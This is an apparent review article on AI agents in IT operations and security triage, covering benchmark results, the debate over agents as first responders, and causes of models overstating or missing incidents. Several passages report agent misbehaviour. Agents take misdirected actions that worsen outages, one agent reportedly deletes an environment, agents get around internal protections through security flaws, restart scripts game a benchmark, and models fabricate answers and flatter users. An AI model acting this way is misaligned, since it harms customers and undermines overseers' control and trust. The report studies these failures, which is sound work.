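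Many programs resend failed requests. If they resend all 100 a second later, the seven servers receive 900 requests instead of 800, and 200 fail. A second after that, the servers receive 1,000. The load keeps growing even though the number of customers has not changed.

The overload can outlast the restart. Once a long queue has formed, the servers may answer so slowly that the customers' programs give up waiting. Suppose each program then tries twice more. The 800 original requests a second become 2,400 attempts, while the ten servers together can handle only 1,000. The three restarted servers are back and nothing is broken, but the servers spend their time on answers nobody is waiting for. With three attempts per request, the queue shrinks only if original requests fall below about 333 a second, so the team would have to turn away nearly 60% of its customers for a while.

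In a metastable failure, a temporary problem pushes a system into overload, and some effect of the overload, such as repeated requests, keeps it there after the problem has gone. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced a framework for such failures and applied it to examples from years of running large systems. They surveyed the remedies engineers had devised after failures occurred, and called it an open problem to find a systematic way of building systems that withstand unknown metastable failures.

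Most needless restarts will not end this way. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written partly by employees of a large cloud company, calls these failures rare and credits existing safeguards with preventing or limiting the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. The calculation also depends heavily on spare capacity. At night, the same ten servers might receive 300 requests a second, and restarting three would leave the others at only 43% of capacity. Restarting one server at a time during the day would leave the other nine at 89%.

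The threshold for a restart therefore changes with the traffic. Because restarts are usually harmless, an agent may learn to treat them as harmless even when traffic makes them risky. If press accounts of the Kiro case are right, an agent can also cause an outage without a chain reaction, since Kiro's chosen fix was to delete the environment.

### One fault at a time

Agents have become fairly good at repairing a single known kind of fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in working online services. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which another language model checks against a list of questions. The agent then tries to repair the service, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the service has recovered.

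The researchers ran every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise", meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. Two agents were general coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Stratus is a specialised operations agent, which they tried with two models:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet / with noise | Successful repair, quiet / with noise |
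|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% |

These agents did not rush into action. On average they ran about 19 to 28 commands that only read data before they changed anything.

The agents struggled to decide which abnormality mattered. Clark and colleagues found that every agent took the first plausible anomaly to be the failure, even when it was noise. In several cases, an agent had already found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it did not fit the noise the agent was pursuing. Such an agent treats a harmless disturbance as serious while overlooking a real fault.

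On 34 problems from older benchmarks, most of which contain a single fault, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.8% of quiet runs. On 13 problems of new kinds, including failing hardware and metastable failures, it did so in 28.2%. Codex's rate fell from 57.8% to 15.4%, and the rate for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7% to 17.9%.

One of the new problems resembles the server example above. The researchers set a hotel-booking service to wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and to retry up to 30 times. They sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded its processors, which set off a storm of retries. In the metastable problems, the agents usually found the fault in the application, but none identified both of the conditions that combined to cause the failure. In one run, Codex found the resource shortage but dismissed the application's part in the failure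 as a side effect.

In another new problem, a disk produced occasional read errors. In the runs that Clark and colleagues describe, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk. An engineer who followed that diagnosis would have rewritten working software while the disk continued to fail.

Agents also repaired the service in 22% to 62% of runs where their initial diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy. Other times it saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. In a quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

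Repeated attempts are useful if each one is harmless, but SREGym does not measure what customers experience between the first attempt and the last. Claude Code and Codex often restarted services, and the command family they used to do so made up 29% to 40% of their changes.

Poorly designed tests can reward restarts that fix nothing. In ITBench, an older benchmark, a script that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by clearing the alert and leaving the defect in place. Clark and colleagues avoid this by checking the system itself. However, all 90 of their problems contain a real failure, so an agent that would attempt a repair on a healthy service is not penalized.

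### Sixty faults in an hour

Operations teams rarely face one isolated fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of three demonstration services (two online shops and a train-ticket site) with simulated customer traffic. Over an hour, it introduced about sixty faults, such as bad code changes, wrong settings and broken connections. About six were active at once on average, and 10 or 11 at the peak. The test then ran for another half hour without new faults.

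Every two minutes the agent had up to 110 seconds to read the alerts, investigate, report incidents and make changes. Nobody told it when a fault began. The researchers' software removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, so the agent received credit for a repair only if it acted before then.

The study measures harm to customers directly. At each moment it takes the share of requests that fail, e(t), and the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, ℓ(t), and multiplies their sum by the number of requests per second, q(t). Service degradation is the total over the whole run:

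D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} × q(t) dt

For example, if a shop receives 10 requests a second and 20% of them fail for a minute, D rises by 120. Tian and colleagues divide the agent's D by the D of a run with the same faults but no agent. A result of 100% means the agent made no difference, and anything higher means customers would have been better off without it.

They tested nine methods that use a language model, each with Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They chose both models for their low price, and neither was the most capable available. Each figure is an average over the three services:

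| Method | How it works | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Retrieves data, then plans all repairs in one model call | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | Diagnoses faults with the help of the program code | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | General coding agent | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | Diagnoses faults with a memory of earlier ones | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 103.1% | 80.7% |
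| OpenSRE | Open-source operations agent | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| ORBIT | Keeps a record of open incidents between rounds | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Keep-agent | Groups alerts by fixed rules, then plans repairs in one model call | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning and tool calls | 86.9% | 100.8% |

With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine methods exceeded 100%, and the average was about 113%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only ReAct exceeded 100%, by less than one percentage point, and the average was 89%. The same method could therefore appear harmful with one model and helpful with the other.

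Some of the agents' changes were clearly misdirected. With Kimi K2.5, 46% of Keep-agent's 69 actions and 47% of RAG's 68 touched no service that had a live fault. These shares slightly overstate how many actions were misdirected, because changing a neighbouring service sometimes helped, and an agent could act just after the fault had gone. But hitting a faulty service took little skill, because so many services had faults. In the smaller shop, which has 11 services, an agent choosing targets at random could have hit a faulty one about half the time.

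The agents found it harder to choose the right remedy than the right target. Of ReAct's 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, 44 targeted a service with an active fault that was never repaired. Averaged over the three services, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. In one case, Claude Code correctly identified a service running a bad version, but first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It then chose the correct remedy, a rollback, too late to take effect before the fault's time ran out.

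The study also measures how often an agent changed services that the incident it cited could not have affected. ReAct did this in 22% of its actions with Kimi K2.5 and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna. For Keep-agent, the figures were about 1% and 0%. No agent attempted an operation that the rules forbade outright, such as deleting the whole environment.

The agents wrote far more reports as faults accumulated. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct's calls to the reporting tool rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per round, and ORBIT's rose from 13.3 to 152.2. Reports grew faster than faults, which were arriving about four times as fast by the end. If each report had paged an engineer, there would have been too many pages to be useful.

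Yet the rise does not show that the agents had become more alarmist, because they used the same tool to group alerts, name causes and update the status of a growing list of open incidents. The study does not deduct points for reporting an incident that does not exist, so we cannot tell from it how many of the reports were false.

The agents failed to act at least as often as they took misplaced action. With Kimi K2.5, OpenSRE missed 67% of the faults, Codex 64% and Claude Code 56%. Keep-agent missed 18%, but it located another 34% and did nothing about them.

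Agents repaired a larger share of faults when their load was lighter. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of the faults in shorter runs with five faults, 18% with ten faults, and 0.6% in the main test. This comparison exaggerates the effect of load, because each fault in the shorter runs stayed active to the end and the agent had more time to fix it.

### Did the agents cause the extra harm?

Several results in the same study are evidence against the idea that agents using Kimi K2.5 made the outages worse by doing too much.

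A simple script with no AI also did worse than taking no action, scoring 111%. The script, which Tian and colleagues call Runbook, looks up each type of alert in a fixed table and then rolls back, scales up or restarts the affected service. Only four of its 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired. If indiscriminate restarts and rollbacks did the damage, the problem is not limited to language models, although four of the Kimi K2.5 methods scored worse than the script.

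OpsMem's score of 124% with Kimi K2.5 is harder to explain, because it made only five changes across its three runs. One bad change to an important service could do a great deal of damage, so five might be enough to explain the score. The score may also have been high by chance.

ORBIT never changed anything, so its scores should have been 100%. They were 92.8% with Kimi K2.5, an apparent 7% reduction in harm, and 98.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna. These gaps give some idea of how large chance differences can be.

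RAG and Keep-agent make the closest comparison because they plan repairs in the same way and differ only in how they group alerts. With Kimi K2.5, they made almost the same number of changes and misdirected almost the same share of them, but RAG scored 150.5% and Keep-agent 92.1%. The number of actions cannot explain that gap. RAG may have made a few much more harmful changes, but the published totals are not enough to tell which actions did the damage.

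The comparison with no agent is unreliable. Tian and colleagues recorded only one such run for each service, so an unusually mild one would make every agent look harmful. The runs also varied in length because some faults take several minutes to set up, and more requests can fail in a longer run.

The same doubts apply to the good results. OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the best score in the table, 77.4%, and Claude Code scored 80.7%, but neither repaired a single fault. Adding capacity might have eased the symptoms, but it would be inconsistent to credit the agents for the good scores while attributing the bad ones to chance.

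Both models had the same baseline, so an unlucky baseline cannot explain the gap between their averages, 113% and 89%. The gap is therefore some evidence that the choice of model matters. SREGym also supports this, since Stratus repaired about half as many failures in quiet runs with Kimi K2.5 as with Sonnet 4.6. To find out whether an agent's own changes cause harm, researchers would need to repeat the run without an agent many times and also run each agent with its changes blocked.

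### Who should answer the first page?

In August 2026, two engineers published opposite views on the future of AI agents in incident response. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should be the first to respond to every alert. Teams set their alarms to go off rarely to avoid waking engineers. In Tane's view, agents could handle far more alerts, so a team could run thousands of checks and investigate weak signals, such as a gradual 3% rise in response times, before they turn into outages.

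Under this plan, the agent closes false alarms and records why, investigates the rest, and pages an engineer only for something new. It delivers most fixes as a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. Anthropic already uses Claude as a first responder in a limited setting, the automated tests and releases of its own software.

Tane, who is building a company on this idea, is right that many pages waste an engineer's evening. But more checks also give an agent more chances to report a fault that does not exist. Suppose it investigates 1,000 weak signals a day, 10 of which point to real faults. At FaulT-Bench's 17% over-diagnosis rate, it would report about 168 false faults. The rate may well be lower for automatic signals than for tickets in which someone insists that something is broken. But even at 2%, false faults would outnumber real ones by about two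 to one, and engineers would have to review a pull request for each.

Tane suggests a trial that any team can run. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access investigates the team's noisiest alert before anyone looks at it, and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent did not. This count would show what the agent misses, but it might not show what the agent makes up, so the team should also count the agent's conclusions that engineers reject.

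Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepting that agents will resolve many incidents but pointing out that they can do so only if they are allowed to change the system without asking. Sooner or later they will meet a failure too complex for them. Tane expects them to call a person at that point, but Hochstein fears that they will first try to fix the problem and make it worse.

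The engineers who arrive late would then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents had changed. They might also have to work against agents that were still making changes. Hochstein compares this to air disasters in which an automatic control system contributed to the crash, and expects more advanced models to be harder to predict.

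Hochstein is making a forecast and cites no outage of this kind. The forecast draws on an OpenAI talk about agents that pursued their goals in ways no colleague would, including by exploiting unknown security flaws to get around internal protections. Those security incidents show that agents can act unexpectedly, but not that they mishandle outages.

SREGym gives a rough idea of how often a person might have to take over such a tangled incident. In quiet runs, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 both misdiagnosed the failure and failed to repair it about 15% of the time. It also tended to make more attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, which is the pattern Hochstein fears. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising when to call for help, which none of these three benchmarks tests.

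*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends giving agents more authority only when tests at that level have shown recovery and acceptable side effects. Tane's trial would not meet this standard, because a read-only agent has no side effects to measure. The trial could justify letting the agent triage alerts, but not restart servers.

Good engineering can make Hochstein's scenario less likely. Stratus can undo a failed change before it tries another, and Clark and colleagues credit this for its high rate of successful repairs. An engineer who takes over from such an agent has fewer changes to untangle. But nobody can undo a restart, and if one has set off a retry storm, the service stays overloaded even after every setting is restored.

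## Why might a model overstate a problem?

The tests of security and operations agents counted false alarms and missed problems, but few isolated a cause. Researchers have studied likely causes in language models more directly, mostly with tasks such as reviewing program code, giving business advice or guessing who wrote a text. Applying their results to incidents therefore takes some guesswork.

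### Poor discrimination or a low bar

An assistant may call a harmless event an attack because it cannot tell the two apart. Or it may tell them apart fairly well but need very little evidence before it raises the alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgement, measures these separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a judge distinguishes real cases from harmless ones, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the judge requires before calling a case real. If H is the share of real cases that the judge flags and F is the share of harmless cases it flags, then

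d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A negative criterion means the judge raises the alarm readily.

| Invented assistant | Real attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
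| Dismissive | 50% | 2% | 2 | +1 |

All three are equally good at recognising attacks and differ only in their criteria. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two real models that differ in this way. On a test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples.

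A low criterion for calling a case serious can also be mistaken for skill. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that rates damage to buildings, points out that when a test contains many serious cases, a model can score higher by raising the alarm more readily, even if it distinguishes cases no better. The same could happen in OpenSec, where every episode contains an attack.

### Neglect of base rates

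An assistant neglects the base rate if it judges an alert by how suspicious it looks and ignores how rare real attacks are. If base-rate neglect were the main cause of overstatement, assistants would overstate severity most where real attacks are rarest, and giving them the base rate would make little difference.

*CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, got better results from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked for an estimate of who was the doctor. They then added that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and asked again. Both models came close to the mathematically correct answer.

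This is weak evidence that the models use base rates well. In at least 99% of trials, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, so whoever performed surgery had to be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. It put the probability that the person was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions where the question about how often doctors and nurses perform surgery came first, but its median answer was 95% when that question came last.

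Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured more precisely how six families of small, openly available models use a stated base rate. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each German text in a set. The prompt said that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of the answer "AI" by 16.

In base models, which have only learned to predict text, the odds typically rose too little, by a factor of 1.2 to 4. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, the odds rose too much in five of the six families, by a factor of 39 to more than 50,000. Part of this increase came from a general tendency to give more extreme odds, and the size of the increase varied with the wording.

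If larger assistants behave the same way, a prompt that says 99% of alerts are false could lead them to dismiss real attacks, and one that says the company is under attack could lead them to escalate almost everything. Both errors would come from giving too much weight to the stated likelihood of an attack, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect. None of these studies used incidents.

### Framing and anchoring

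Framing is the effect of a task's wording on a judgment, and anchoring is the effect of a verdict or number seen beforehand. Both could affect triage, because an alert usually arrives with a title and a severity label. An assistant prone to anchoring would rate the same log entries as more severe under "critical: ransomware suspected" than under "unusual file activity".

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, and changed only the sentences around the code. One version warned that a missed flaw could cause a serious breach. Another noted that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms. On C and C++ code, the share of flaws the models caught was 25 percentage points higher with the warning than with the reassurance. The share of harmless code they flagged was also about 26 points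 higher, so their flags were no more likely to be right.

Nearly all of the gap in detection came from the reassuring version, which lowered the share of flaws found by 25 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning barely changed it. In this experiment, framing mainly caused models to miss flaws. The warning may have had little effect because every prompt already gave the models the role of a security reviewer.

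To test anchoring, the researchers added that an automated analysis had marked the code either "safe" or "vulnerable". The table shows how four of the models' answers changed when "vulnerable" replaced "safe":

| Model | Flawed code flagged (percentage points) | Harmless code flagged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
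| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |

GPT 5.2 moved away from the label, so a team cannot assume that an alarming label makes every assistant more alarmist. Models often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw. An assistant that did this during an incident would raise the severity and give a wrong reason for it.

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) is closer to incident response because it had models score strategies for defending a network. The reassuring label again had the larger effect. Labelling a poor strategy "optimal" raised its score by 1.68 points, while labelling the best strategy "poor" lowered its score by 0.44.

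### Deference to tools and to users

Besides labels, assistants receive specific claims from other software, for example that a firewall blocked a connection. An assistant that accepts such claims without checking them would overreact to false alarms and miss attacks after false assurances.

Liu and Gao (2026) tested both errors in *Trusting the Tool*. Eleven model configurations looked for flaws in C and C++ functions using notes from an analysis program. The researchers falsified some of the notes, listing a missing safety check as present in some flawed functions and an existing check as missing in some repaired ones.

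The false assurances were more harmful than the false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they cut the share of flawed functions that deepseek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Seven other models showed the same asymmetry on average, and false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

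When told to check every claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually have caught the false assurances earlier but had not checked them. Deference to tools therefore seems to explain missed attacks better than it explains alarmism.

An assistant may be more likely to believe a false alarm in a real incident. The models in Liu and Gao's study could disprove an alarm by reading the function they were given, but the evidence that a suspicious login is legitimate, such as a contractor's work order, is often missing from the logs. A severity label alone also gives the assistant nothing specific to check, which may be why the labels in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment increased false alarms in most models.

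Agents can also misread the output of their own tools. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tests agents on faults in cloud systems, describes an agent that tried to connect to the wrong port and took the resulting failure for a symptom of the outage. It does not estimate how common such mistakes are. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a study of general tool use, 6% to 26% of runs with a failing tool ended in a confident answer that the agent had made up, usually because it had accepted faulty data when the data first appeared.

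Deference to users, or sycophancy, could have a similar effect. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises research that found it in several leading models and traced it partly to training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that match their expectations. An anxious manager might get a higher severity rating than a calm engineer with the same logs, while an engineer who hopes the problem is minor might get a lower one.

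The evidence from operations is less supportive. In FaulT-Bench, agents invented no more faults for demanding users than for apologetic ones. But both groups reported a fault, so the comparison does not show how an agent responds to someone who thinks nothing is wrong.

### Pressure to explain and to find something

People in the middle of an incident want to know what is broken and what to do. This may discourage an assistant from saying that the cause is not yet clear from the evidence. Okumura tested four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but neither had clearly caused the other. In one, companies that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs on average.

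When the models were asked for an academic analysis, 92% to 100% of each model's answers gave a specific reason to doubt that one thing had caused the other, compared with only 7% to 18% when they were asked for advice to present to management. In the five scenarios where they were asked for a plan or a justification, 1 of 200 answers expressed such doubt. A follow-up sentence asking them to reconsider the causal relationships raised the rate to between 73% and 100%.

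The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of helpfulness. Both the academic prompt and the follow-up mentioned causal relationships, so the models were partly following instructions. Still, the results show that a model can recognise weak causal evidence but leave the warning out of its advice.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found a related problem with actual incident reports. When the reports were sparse, models invented plausible-sounding causes. One model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" for failed file uploads, when the cause was a configuration change in the software that distributes traffic. Such answers can send engineers to the wrong place. They do not necessarily overstate severity, because a model expected to name a cause could just as easily invent a harmless one for a real attack.

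It is also hard for an agent to know when to stop looking. Finding a failed disk can end a search, but no single log entry proves that a whole system is healthy. An agent that keeps searching will eventually find something odd, as happened in FaulT-Bench. Those agents could answer that there was no fault, but that option is evidently not enough without a rule for when the evidence justifies it.

In *Causely* (2026), an operations agent working from raw monitoring data reported an incident on a healthy system. When the company's software supplied a finding of "no active root cause", the agent assessed the system's health correctly every time. The company was testing its own product. Its software had also effectively given the agent the answer, so the test shows that an agent can use a clear finding of health but not that it could reach one alone.

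A model may be more likely to overstate a problem when it is asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix together. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs when given such a prompt. Incident assistants usually get the same combined request. In Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench, as described in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty hardware designs. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Most of these models were more prone to false alarms than to missed faults, but the wide range in false alarms suggests that the problem is avoidable.

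### Stated confidence

Suppose an assistant assigns 90% confidence to each of 20 events being a real incident, and 12 are. It was right 60% of the time, so its confidence was 30 percentage points too high. With only 20 events, its long-run accuracy could be from about 39% to 78%, but even the top of that range is well below 90%.

Researchers often combine such gaps into one number, the expected calibration error. They group judgements by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same assistant was "60% sure" of 30 other events and 15 were real, the gap in that group is 10 points. The overall error is then

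(20 × 30 + 30 × 10) / 50 = 18 percentage points.

This number does not show whether the assistant is overconfident or underconfident, or whether it can rank alerts. If 9% of flagged alerts are real, an assistant that says "9%" about every one is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its answers to decide which alert to open first.

A proper scoring rule gives an assistant the best average score when it states the probability it actually believes. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a real incident and 0 for a harmless event. Of the first 20 events, 12 were real incidents and 8 were harmless. Saying "90%" for each gives an average penalty of (12 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.33, compared with 0.24 for saying "60%".

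Overconfidence leads to overreaction when the probability needed to justify an action falls between the true probability and the higher one the assistant states. For example, if taking a server offline is justified only above 80%, an assistant that states 90% when the true probability is 60% would make the action seem justified when it isn't.

Post-training appears to be one cause of overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research which found that base models usually assign well-calibrated probabilities to the next word, and that post-training makes this calibration significantly worse. In one common method, a second model is trained on which answers people prefer and then scores the assistant's answers. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that these scoring models often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct,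 which trains the assistant to sound sure.

Other rewards can have the opposite effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some rewards that favour overconfidence and others that favour underconfidence, and its experiments produced both.

A model's internal activity can contain better information than its answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that predicts well whether a model's answer is correct but is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. Laubrock found a similar gap in the authorship task, where simple classifiers could separate human from AI texts by reading the models' internal activity, while the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

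Post-training made the authorship answers worse on average but improved answers about whether statements containing a negation were true, so it does not damage judgement in general. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave four models feedback on their earlier confidence, which cut average calibration error by 58% without retraining. This too suggests that part of the problem is how models report confidence.

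These studies used general questions and texts. An assistant can also be overconfident that an alert is harmless. Canale's models could close an alert only when they were fairly sure it was benign, so they were wrongly confident about every attack they closed.

### Two hypotheses without a direct test

Companies are more likely to publish accounts of serious breaches and outages than of false alarms. A model that learned from those accounts might overestimate an alert's severity, especially for well-known threats such as ransomware.

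Medicine is only loosely comparable to incident response. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's diagnoses were much less accurate for rare diseases, and attributes this to how often diseases appear in medical texts. But *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested recognised healthy patients better than ill ones, even though medical writing is mostly about illness. If models simply reported what their training texts describe most often, they should have recognised ill patients better.

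The other hypothesis is that an agent tends to recommend containment because its instructions list containment tools. Dong and colleagues tested a related question, but in everyday physical situations. They asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Of the 21 models with the most reliable estimates, 18 answered yes less often than the evidence warranted, so mentioning a tool does not necessarily bias a model toward using it.

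The same models accepted actions that left the situation no better about as often as they accepted helpful ones. For example, they approved tools that would replace a slight problem with an equally large one in the opposite direction. But they held back when the situation was already normal. An incident agent with these tendencies might leave a healthy server alone but apply a pointless fix to one with a minor fault. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to give an agent the same incidents with and without containment tools.

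### Causes that push the other way

The ALERT-BENCH results suggest that an agent that treats an empty search as reassurance will miss attacks. Empty searches and dismissals could also be linked because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise.

A comparison by Tsegai and colleagues supports the first explanation. ReAct and the simplest design escalated similar numbers of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records (79 and 85, respectively), but ReAct ended up with no records much more often.

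An empty search may only mean that the agent used the wrong word. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) searched a commercial database of companies' staff. The term "vp" returned 28,417 records, while "vice_president" returned none and gave no error message. A log search with a wrong field name could miss an intruder in the same way.

Training can also make a model more dismissive. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on a small triage model that had already learned from labelled examples. The model closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before this step and between 43% and 86% afterwards, depending on the run. A second round of learning from labelled examples, used in place of reinforcement learning, reduced the rate to 13%.

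### Which account fits errors in both directions?

A shifting criterion explains more of the evidence than any cause that biases models in only one direction. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, changes in wording made models flag more of both the flawed and the harmless code. Laubrock found that changing the stated base rate moved the criterion by 1.19 on average but sensitivity by only 0.14. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on which requests models refuse.

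The criterion also varies between models of the same size. Dong and colleagues found that one release of Mistral-Small-24B was too reluctant to act and that a later release was too ready to act. They could shift a model's criterion by altering its internal activity, without significantly changing its sensitivity.

GPT-4.1's inconsistent results partly fit this account. Its results on Rieger and colleagues' laboratory alerts give a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a neutral criterion of 0. In the simplest ALERT-BENCH design, its criterion was about +1.4, a strong bias towards dismissing alerts. Its sensitivity was also much higher, at about 3.3, perhaps because the benign alerts were easier to recognise.

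A shifting criterion cannot explain why false assurances misled Liu and Gao's models more than false alarms did, since a shift in readiness to report a problem would have changed both effects equally. It also cannot explain why reviewing its own decisions led GPT-4.1 to make more errors overall in ALERT-BENCH. These results depend on what evidence the model gathered and whether it checked that evidence.

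The best explanation is that two causes combine. When evidence is missing or unchecked, real incidents are hard to tell from harmless events, and the model's training, the prompt and the answers it can choose from determine how it classifies the doubtful cases. If this is right, telling an alarmist assistant to be calmer will mostly replace false alarms with missed attacks, while better evidence could reduce both.

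## Do responders follow an alarmist assistant?

People often follow a wrong automated warning, but they can learn to stop responding when false warnings are frequent. In one working SOC, researchers recorded an assistant's draft verdicts and the analysts' final decisions. The analysts rejected much of the advice that looked alarmist, but they accepted every benign verdict, so the records are weak evidence that attacks weren't missed.

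### Early experiments on automated warnings

Much of the early research on automation bias used flight simulators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to do a tracking task while watching a set of gauges. Some also had an automated aid that flagged when a gauge needed attention and gave instructions for responding. The aid was usually right but sometimes gave no alert or a wrong instruction, while the gauges were always accurate.

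When the aid stayed silent, students who had it responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students without it. The researchers called these misses errors of omission. Students also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time even though the gauges contradicted them. An alarmist assistant would mainly cause errors of commission, while one that dismisses attacks would cause errors of omission.

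Professionals made the same mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots received a false message about an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the ones a machine seems to be handling. In a 1993 experiment, people watched for failures in an automatic engine monitor while doing two other tasks. They caught 82% of failures when the monitor's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Responders may therefore check an assistant with a steady record less closely than an erratic one.

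The review found these errors in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Some people follow wrong advice even after seeing readings that contradict it.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

Newer studies confirm that experts can be misled, but the influence they show is more gradual than in the early experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with predictions from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

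The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires. Severity ratings also have thresholds, so a small shift in judgement can change who gets called to an incident.

In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), a specialist whose first estimate was on the right side of the decision threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a mistake, so specialists who crossed the threshold to agree with the AI were wrong more often than right. Their estimates still became more accurate overall, with average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

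The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the specialist had been wrong from the start, so the error rate must be higher among assessments where this error was possible. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect how much a person's estimates vary over two weeks.

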